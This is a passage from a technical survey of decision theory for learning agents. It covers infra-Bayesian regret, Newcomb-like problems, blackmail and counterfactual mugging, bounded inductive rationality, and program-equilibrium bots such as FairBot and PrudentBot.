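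This result depends on whether the predictor foresees the exploration that a learner must sometimes do, or only its usual behaviour. If it foresees only the usual behaviour, a learner that usually takes one box finds $1,001,000 whenever it tries both, so it shifts to two-boxing. The opaque box is empty from then on, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that learners that estimate the value of each act can converge only to ratifiable policies, whose acts remain best on the assumption that the agent follows them (cited in Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). One-boxing is not ratifiable against this predictor, so trial and error alone does not secure the $1,000,000.

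### Regret and learnable classes

Regret measures how much an agent loses while it learns. If the best policy in some comparison class earns V per round on average, and the agent receives r₁, r₂ and so on, its regret over T rounds is

Regret(T) = T · V − E[r₁ + … + r_T]

In repeated Newcomb with a perfect predictor, V is $1,000,000. An agent that takes both boxes for 20 rounds and one box after that has a total regret of 20 × $999,000, or about $20 million, however long it plays, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent that always takes both boxes adds $999,000 to its regret every round.

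A class of hypotheses is learnable if one algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes this precise by requiring the largest regret over the class to grow no faster than Tᵖ, for some p below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret is √T, the agent's regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and after a million rounds it is 0.001 per round. Some classes are not learnable, for instance because they include traps, in which a single mistake does permanent damage.

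### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each of its hypotheses and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. When it isn't, the problem is non-realizable, and more evidence may not help.

Suppose a learner in repeated Newcomb considers only hypotheses in which the opaque box is full with some fixed probability, whatever the learner does. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each hypothesis, so the learner takes both boxes. It finds the opaque box empty each time and grows more confident that the box is almost never full. Its forecasts are excellent, but it earns $999,000 less per round than it would by one-boxing, because it never considers the hypothesis that the contents depend on its choice.

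Adding that one hypothesis would fix this example, but no list can include everything. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* treats non-realizability as the realistic setting because the world is so complex. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy discussed the difficulty that arises when the environment contains the agent. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The agent is therefore too complex to include in its own hypothesis space, and so is any predictor that fully computes what the agent will do. Kosoy regards this as a special case of non-realizability and expects the same remedy to work for both.

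### A set of probabilities in place of one

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe after each act, rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis does not specify which distribution in the set is right, or even whether the same one applies every time.

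Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it are much harder to predict and may react to what it did earlier. Suppose it can carry a tray through an empty corridor, where it succeeds 70% of the time, or through a busy one, where it succeeds between 50% and 95% of the time depending on how people behave. The agent scores each act by its worst-case expectation. If M(a) is the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after act a, and r is the reward, the score is

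f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r]

The empty corridor scores 0.7 and the busy one 0.5, so the robot takes the empty corridor. The agent applies the same rule to whole policies, choosing the one whose worst expected result is best.

Regret needs a matching definition. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's total reward with T times the best worst-case score, in whichever environment consistent with M makes the shortfall largest:

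Regret(M, T) = max over environments in M of (T · maxₐ f(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T])

An agent with low regret on M is therefore guaranteed nearly 0.7 per trip if M is true. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent must have low regret on all of them. If the robot also has the hypothesis that the busy corridor works at least 90% of the time, and this is true, it must average nearly 0.9. So the agent is cautious only about what its hypotheses leave open.

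Worst-case reasoning usually has trouble with new information. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent must choose between two bets. The red bet pays $90 if the ball is red or yellow, and the black bet pays $90 if it is black or yellow. The red bet is worth $30 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The black bet is worth $60 whatever the proportion. The agent plans to choose black, and then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply discards the yellow cases, it abandons its plan and switches to red, because red is still worth at least $30, while black might be worth nothing if all 60 of the other balls were yellow.

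The infra-Bayesian update avoids this. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, each distribution in the set carries an extra number, and when an observation rules out some outcomes, the update adds their expected value to that number. If y of the balls are yellow, the excluded cases contribute y dollars to either bet. Red then scores 30 + y, which is $30 at worst, and black scores (60 − y) + y, which is always $60. The agent keeps to its plan because it still counts what it would have received in cases it now knows did not happen. If every set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

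### Newcomb's problem in four cases

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies these ideas to a perfect predictor. The hypothesis does not specify how likely each prediction is, so any prediction could be the worst case. With two predictions and two acts, there are four pairs of prediction and act.

| Prediction | Act | Payoff | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | Yes |
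| Both boxes | One box | $0 | No |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | No |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | Yes |

A perfect predictor is never wrong, so the agent should ignore the two pairs in which the action and the prediction don't match. One-boxing then brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing brings $1,000, so the agent takes one box. If all four pairs counted, one-boxing would bring $0 at worst and two-boxing $1,000, so a worst-case reasoner would take both boxes.

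To remove the mismatched pairs, the theory uses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction. The theory also measures outcomes by losses, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the agent looks for the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. A mismatched pair has a total probability of 0, so its expected loss is also 0. Since no loss can be lower, a mismatched pair can never make a policy look worse. The equivalent method for rewards, called the Nirvana trick, is to promise an infinite reward whenever the prediction fails.

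A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked whether this is just EDT with no credence in mistaken predictions. The reply was that the two agree exactly in Newcomb's problem but differ in other problems, such as counterfactual mugging. The device is also relevant to Schwarz's complaint that FDT has to reason from false mathematics. An infra-Bayesian agent does not need to work out what would happen if it acted against a correct prediction, because its hypothesis gives that case no weight.

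Harder problems need a model with several steps. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of a world with a hidden state. The agent's acts change the state with given probabilities, and the agent sees only some signs of it. A supra-POMDP replaces these probabilities with sets of contributions. It models a Newcomb-like problem as follows.

1. At the start of each episode, the hidden state takes on a predicted policy, and any policy is possible.
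2. As long as the agent acts as that policy would, observations arrive with the probabilities stated in the problem.
3. If the agent acts differently, all the probability on that branch disappears.
4. When the episode ends, the state takes on a new prediction, which may differ from the last.

### Blackmail and counterfactual mugging

XOR blackmail has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail case. A homeowner has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the homeowner will pay, writes a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says that exactly one of two things is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is true.

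As before, an EDT agent pays and is worse off for it. Homeowners who would pay receive the letter 99% of the time and lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for homeowners who would refuse.

The next table gives expected losses in the supra-POMDP for this problem and for counterfactual mugging with a prize of $10,000. In the mugging, winning $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1, so getting nothing is a loss of about 0.99.

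| Problem and policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail: pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail: refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.01** |
| Mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | **0.5** |
| Mugging: refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A wrong prediction removes only some of the probability here. If the mugger expects refusal and the agent pays, the agent contradicts the prediction only when the coin lands heads. After tails, the agent gets nothing and has done nothing to contradict the prediction, so that half of the probability still counts, with an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Even so, the worst case for each policy is when the predictor is right. The agent refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger, which are the best policies ex ante.

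In comments from 2019, Kosoy gives a simpler explanation of why a learner would refuse the blackmailer. Under one partial hypothesis, termites appear 1% of the time, whatever letters arrive and whatever the agent pays. An agent that believes this hypothesis can keep its average loss to $10,000 by refusing. Under a rival hypothesis, paying prevents termites. The agent's observations never refute the rival, since nobody who pays after a letter ever finds termites. But the rival guarantees very little, because it leaves open whether a letter will come, and without a letter the worst case is a loss of $1 million. The agent has to do at least as well as the best guarantee from any of its true hypotheses, so the rival has no effect on its behaviour.

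In the same discussion, Kosoy thought that this method could not handle counterfactual mugging. None of the models she then allowed could represent a predictor that responds to what the agent would do in a case that did not occur, and she could not see how an agent would learn such a fact from observation. She suggested letting the agent make commitments that the predictor can see. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough, and Kosoy answered that the commitments should expire. She was also not convinced that every sophisticated agent ought to solve the problem. By the 2021 interview, she counted counterfactual mugging among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves.

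The supra-POMDP requires no commitments, because the predicted policy is part of the hidden state. An agent that always refuses would never see the $10,000 and might conclude that nobody ever wins it. But if this supra-POMDP is among its hypotheses, and the class is learnable, an agent with low regret cannot keep refusing. Under this hypothesis, paying yields an average of $4,950 per episode and refusing yields $0, so the agent must give paying a serious trial, and it then starts to receive the prizes.

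### Transparent boxes

When both boxes are transparent, the result depends on what the predictor asks. If she asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, the supra-POMDP selects the best policy, which is again to leave the $1,000 if the large box is empty and take both boxes if it is full.

In the standard version, the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and the method fails if she is perfect. An agent with one of the best policies takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

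| Predicted act if full / if empty | Large box | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Large box alone / large box alone | Full | The agent gets $1,000,000 |
| Large box alone / both | Full | The agent gets $1,000,000 |
| Both / large box alone | Empty | The agent takes both, a contradiction |
| Both / both | Empty | The agent takes both and gets $1,000 |

The problem is in the last row, where the prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent can never prove it wrong because the box is empty. No probability disappears, and the worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer the policy that would earn a million, and the agent learns to expect an empty box whichever policy it follows.

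A little noise fixes this. Suppose the predictor fills the large box with a small probability ε even when she expects the agent to take both. If she keeps wrongly expecting this of an agent that would take the full box alone, the box will eventually be full and the agent will prove her wrong. Each episode with the false prediction removes a fraction ε of the remaining probability. With ε at 1%, about 37% is left after 100 episodes and 0.004% after 1,000. The false prediction soon has almost no weight, so the worst case over many episodes comes close to a million per episode. For an agent that takes both boxes, the prediction is right and no probability is lost, so its worst case never improves. With enough episodes, taking the full box alone is the better policy.

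The general condition is called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if there is some optimal policy π* such that any policy that behaves as π* would in every situation it actually meets is also optimal. With a perfect predictor, an agent that always takes both transparent boxes only sees an empty one, and there it behaves like the agent in the table. Yet it earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the condition fails. With the predictor who is right 99% of the time, every policy sometimes meets a full box and sometimes an empty one, so any two different policies differ in a situation they actually meet, and the condition holds. Opaque Newcomb, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the version where the prediction is about an empty box satisfy the condition without any noise.

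The last theorem of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* concerns a problem that satisfies pseudocausality and repeats forever, with each episode counting γ times as much as the one before. As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the lowest loss in the original problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit also becomes optimal for the original problem.

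The proof generalises the argument about noise. Under pseudocausality, a wrong prediction can make the optimal policy do worse than it should only if some probability disappears. Each such prediction shrinks the weight of everything after it by at least a fixed proportion, so only a limited number of them can matter, and their effect is negligible when γ is close to 1. The theorem describes what is optimal for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. A learner also needs the hypothesis to belong to a class it can learn.

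### How fast such an agent can learn

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". Appel and Kosoy's 2025 bounds improve on them considerably. One part of their algorithm predicts what will follow each act, using a simulated market in which every hypothesis bets against the current forecast. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, it would eventually win more money than the market contains, which is impossible, so the forecasts must eventually become consistent with it. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. The other part of the algorithm chooses acts that either earn high reward or help distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

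The agent's regret depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the reward the agent has to risk because it cannot yet distinguish certain hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy prove that the hypothesis class is learnable if good forecasts are attainable and this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's forecasts improve. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class.

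They improve the known bounds in two settings. In robust linear bandits, where a set of linear constraints links acts to outcomes, regret still grows as √T, but it is now proportional to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class instead of its square. The other setting consists of repeated episodes with S states, A acts and H steps, in which an adversary can influence every step. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

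H · √(S³ · A · T)

The regret bound in earlier work grew as T^(2/3). Going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies the older bound by about 22 and the new one by 10. Appel and Kosoy have no efficient way to run their algorithm in this setting, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm has regret of order √T. Their hypotheses are sets of ordinary probability distributions, without the missing probability in the supra-POMDPs, so the bounds do not directly show how quickly an agent would learn to pay the mugger.

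Aryal and colleagues wrote a working program, which they describe as the first proof of concept of its kind. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment that its hypotheses only partly described, their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. The test cases are small, but they show that a computer can carry out the infra-Bayesian update without listing every possible history.

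### What regret should be compared with

Demski accepts that theories of choice should account for learning, but he doubts that Kosoy's notion of regret captures everything an agent might regret. In the discussion under Finnveden's essay, he considers a predictor who learns from the agent's past choices. Kosoy says the agent will converge to one-boxing because it discovers that taking one box now leads the predictor to fill the box later. Demski replies that the meetings may be far apart and the agent may be impatient. If today's choice determines only the next prediction, two-boxing gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 next time. The agent will take both boxes if a dollar at the next meeting is worth less than a tenth of a cent to it today.

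Kosoy defends two-boxing for an impatient agent, since the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later and two-boxing gives it that. Demski answers that impatience is not the real issue. If the predictor can also study the agent's source code before the first meeting, an agent that predictably takes one box is richer from the first round. Demski would like a definition of regret that counts the difference between what the two-boxer gets and what it would have gotten had it been that agent.

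Kosoy expects a learning agent to take both boxes when the predictor reads the agent's code and ignores its choices, and she doubts that all such tests are fair. She once joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming it defects only because it knows you will. No agent could improve its result by responding to that comment. Demski agrees that a predictor can be too weak to be worth responding to, so they disagree about cases where the prediction is good but the agent's experience gives the agent no way to influence it.

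### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a criterion for learners that does not use regret. An agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis likewise specifies a recommended option and a promised reward. The criterion applies to a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can run within a given time limit, and it has two conditions.

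- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis must have failed. Its record is the sum, over the tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised, and this must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

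Suppose that in every round the agent can take 0.4 for certain or bet on a new, remote binary digit of pi, which it cannot compute in time. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard Bayesian theory only requires the agent to work out the digit, whereas the new criterion gives usable advice. If the digits look random to the agent, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 will earn about 0.5 per test, so its record improves and the agent cannot go on rejecting it. The same holds for a promise of 0.499, or any other value below 0.5. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 0.5, and because it may not overestimate, it must earn 0.5 on average, which requires betting in nearly every round. If the certain payment were 0.6, the agent would take it by similar reasoning.

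Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets each of them bid again occasionally. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, but it cannot run within their limit, so it too is outside its own hypothesis space.

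In Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises the million is right whenever the agent follows it, so the agent learns to one-box. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents generally side with EDT in such cases. Siding with EDT loses the agents money when the boxes are transparent. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent sometimes sees a full box, and a hypothesis that then recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000 is right in every test. The agent has to follow it, so it will rarely find the box full. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right hypothesis learns to leave the $1,000. The two criteria thus disagree about the same cases as updateful and updateless theories, although both are criteria for learners.

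Oesterheld and colleagues also object to regret as a standard. Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered two options. Option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that always takes A earns 0.5 per round, which is as well as any agent can do. But regret is usually measured against the best single option in hindsight, and B would have paid 1 each time, so this agent's regret is 0.5 per round. An agent that alternates earns only 0.25 per round, but its regret is also only 0.25, because always taking either option would have earned 0.5 on average. A deterministic agent that wanted to minimise this kind of regret would therefore halve its income. Randomising in a way that whoever sets the payoffs cannot predict removes the conflict, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomising.

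This is a good objection to regret measured in hindsight, but it does not apply to Appel and Kosoy's version, which compares the agent's results with what a true hypothesis guarantees for the acts the agent performs. Under the true hypothesis here, A brings 0.5 and B brings 0, so an agent that always takes A has no regret. Both criteria judge an option by the results of choosing it, and neither requires knowing what an untaken option would have brought.

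A folk theorem describes the possible long-run outcomes when two of these agents play each other. In game theory, folk theorems are results showing that a great many outcomes are possible. Here, for any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed choice, there are agents satisfying the criterion whose play converges to that mixture, or to one as close to it as desired. Conversely, if the hypotheses include at least the very simplest ones, no such agent averages less in the long run than it could guarantee itself.

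In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting guarantees 1, so two such agents can learn to cooperate and receive 2 each. This doesn't depend on threats of later punishment, because the criterion concerns only the reward in the current round. For them to cooperate, any hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than 2 must fail its tests, which it will if the other player tends to defect in the same rounds. Learners that minimise regret in the usual way always end up defecting. The theorem also allows many outcomes other than full cooperation. For example, two agents might both cooperate in 60% of rounds, while in the other 40% the first defects and the second cooperates. The first then averages 2.4 and the second 1.2, and both satisfy the criterion.

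## Judging a procedure by how it fares against other reasoners

Two learners can both satisfy the criterion of bounded inductive rationality and still miss outcomes that would be better for both. A further criterion is how well a procedure does when the other parties can read, predict or reason about it.

Four properties come up repeatedly in this work.

- The agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself.
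- It gets at least its security level, which is the most it can guarantee whatever the others do.
- When it meets agents that also have these properties, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it exists.
- It gives others no reason to threaten it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1, so the security level is 1. Nobody gains by threatening an agent that always defects, because no threat changes what it does, but it gets only 1 against a copy of itself. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 against a copy and 0 against a defector.

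The third property has to be limited to suitable partners. Against an opponent that always defects, there are two possible outcomes: both get 1, or the agent gets 0 and the opponent gets 3. Only the second is Pareto optimal, so an agent that insisted on Pareto optimality against everyone would have to let defectors exploit it.

The fourth property rules out some agents that always choose the best reply. Suppose an opponent commits to cooperating with probability 60% if the agent cooperates, and to defecting if the agent defects. Cooperating gets the agent 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting gets it 1, so an agent that takes the commitment as given cooperates. The opponent then averages 2.4, more than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. If the agent would predictably defect against any such commitment, the opponent would get only 1 by making it, and would do better to cooperate fully.

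### Program equilibrium

To cooperate with some opponents and not others, an agent needs information about what they will do. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other programs and returns an act. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) studied such games, and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) gave their Nash equilibria the name "program equilibrium".

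All three found the same way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which is to submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change programs.

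This equilibrium breaks easily. Adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Oesterheld gives another example in an interview (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs express the same idea, yet they defect against each other.

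The players could agree on the exact code beforehand, but often they write their programs at different times and never talk. They could also list acceptable opponents, but the list would cover only the programs they had thought of. Looser tests of the code are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and he thinks the winner included those words and defected anyway.

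### FairBot and Löb's theorem

An obvious improvement is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs try this, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on.

FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how programs behave. If these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable.

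When FairBot meets another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the definition. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem, which was the earlier obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The notation □A means that A is provable in Peano arithmetic.

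1. The second FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the first does, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. Peano arithmetic proves both facts by examining the two programs.
2. It follows that if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

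The outcome depends on whether each program tries to prove that the other cooperates or that it defects. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the four steps shows that both defect.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact code, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs from different axioms, provided the two sets of axioms have enough in common. A practical FairBot would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches. Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough, because Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of bounded length.

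FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and so gets 2 from them when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue, because nobody feels obliged to repay many unconditional cooperators. For example, someone with a cold could describe the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into a more dangerous form, but they would not infect their friends in return.

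PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof may use the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against such a program only because there is no proof that the program cooperates, and proving that a false statement has no proof requires that axiom.

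The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. Barasz and colleagues prove that proof-based agents of this kind need some test involving a third party. If an agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. The agent then can't distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates, so it must cooperate with both.

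### Cooperation by simulation

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, even if running it is easy. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows how a program can simulate its opponent without the two simulating each other forever. The program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

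When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but has a chance ε of stopping instead. The probability of at least k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the process halts with probability 1. If ε is 5%, the average number of simulations is 19, and the chance of 100 or more is about 0.6%. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on outwards until both players cooperate.

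This program is a best reply to itself. At an ε of 5%, an opponent that always defects averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, compared with 2 for one that always cooperates. Defecting some of the time is also worse than always cooperating. Each percentage point by which the opponent lowers its chance of cooperating directly adds 0.01 to its payoff, but it also lowers the program's chance of cooperating by 0.95 points, which reduces the opponent's payoff by 0.019.

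The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with defectors. Against an opponent that always defects, it averages 0.95, slightly less than its security level. Reducing ε to 1% raises the average payoff to 0.99 but increases the average number of simulations between two copies to 99.

Small changes in the rule can destroy the equilibrium. *prediction based robust cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than it expects from its opponent, and notes that NicerBot is not a best reply to itself. If ε is 5%, an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time still gets full cooperation, for an average payoff of 2.05.

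Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs about them, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) takes up this question. Suppose FairBot could prove that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate with it. FairBot would then cooperate and Oesterheld's program would copy it, so Oesterheld's program would be certain to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can therefore prove that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate.

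With three players, each program has two others to simulate. When ε is 5%, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the total can grow forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program acts without simulating if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it removes numbers from the front of the list and simulates the others with the rest, which limits how deep the simulations can go. The programs can also simulate several earlier stages to work out who defected first and whom to punish. The paper also proves that without a shared list, simulation cannot support every outcome that comparing source code can.

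Researchers generally agree that FairBot and Oesterheld's program are more robust than CliqueBot, but they lack a definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that the notion is still intuitive, and that it is unclear how severely to punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. One partial definition requires a program to treat opponents alike if they behave alike. Filan observed that this doesn't quite capture what is wrong with CliqueBot. Two differently written CliqueBots do not behave alike, because each cooperates only with its own code.

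### Choosing among equilibria

These programs show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it is not the only one, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a set of average payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by randomising independently and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. In two-player games, this lowest payoff equals the player's security level.

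The construction resembles CliqueBot. The players' programs specify the part each will play and punish anyone who submits something else. The split of 2.4 and 1.2 from the 60% offer example can therefore be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. The player who gets 1.2 cannot do better by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, leaving them with at most 1.

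Pareto optimality rules out mutual defection but not this unequal outcome, since the player who gets 1.2 could gain only at the other's expense. Because the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, 2 each is an obvious choice. In Chicken, the security level is 0. The program equilibria include both drivers swerving, and either driver going straight while the other swerves. If each driver submits a program designed for the equilibrium that favours them, they crash and get −10 each. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. The natural counterparts of FairBot in other games leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and no method for solving it.

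Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that FairBot already contains a repeated game. One can work out round by round what proof-based agents do, counting a statement as provable in a round if it was true in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier ones, so every statement counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the opponent defects, and from then on it always defects, which is the grim trigger strategy from repeated games. The same method explains why programs that defect on proof of defection end up defecting, because their condition is also met in the first round.

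Repeated games also have a folk theorem, which allows very bad outcomes as well as good ones. On Demski's reading, then, FairBot turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where cooperation is stable but the players still have to coordinate on it.

Learning doesn't guarantee that they will. Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents more or less automatically reach Nash equilibria in repeated two-player games, but calls how they do it disappointing. The agents are guaranteed only their security level, and by the folk theorem any payoffs above that level can occur in equilibrium. To secure that level, they have to learn the rules of the game but nothing about each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee is 1 per round, which they could get by always defecting. Kosoy has since claimed that a modified kind of infra-Bayesian agent converges to Pareto-optimal outcomes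 under further assumptions, though she has not written out the full proof.

In Chicken, a UDT agent can settle on going straight against an updateful driver, who will swerve if they foresee this. Two UDT agents have more difficulty with each other, because each would like to settle its policy before considering the other's, which leads to a commitment race. Demski compares their position to writing decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. A shared prior would help them choose compatible policies, but he sees no reason to expect separate agents to have one. He concludes that agents probably need to learn about each other, at least by calculation, before they can select an equilibrium.

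Knowing more about the opponent can also be a disadvantage. Commenters on Demski's essay discuss a proof-based version of UDT that goes straight in Chicken if it can prove that its opponent will swerve, and otherwise swerves. A human who understands this can go straight. The UDT agent has enough computing power to foresee the human's choice, so it swerves and gets 0 while the human gets 3. It therefore lacks the fourth property. One commenter suggests that an agent should crash into anyone who became stubborn in order to exploit it, since a clever opponent would foresee the crash and not become stubborn. Another replies that this version of UDT doesn't do that. The agent would also need to recognise such opponents, because if it crashes into someone who would have gone straight anyway, it loses 10 and deters nobody.

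### The grain-of-truth problem

To learn about each other, agents must each be able to consider the strategy the other actually uses. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every Bayesian player in a repeated game gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict one another and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

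The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so a class of strategies has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone else defects, and then defect forever. A player who is sure that the other will first defect in round 10 does best by defecting from round 9, and that strategy belongs to the same class. A much richer class, such as all strategies that a computer can carry out, usually fails because a computer generally can't calculate the best response to uncertainty over all of them.

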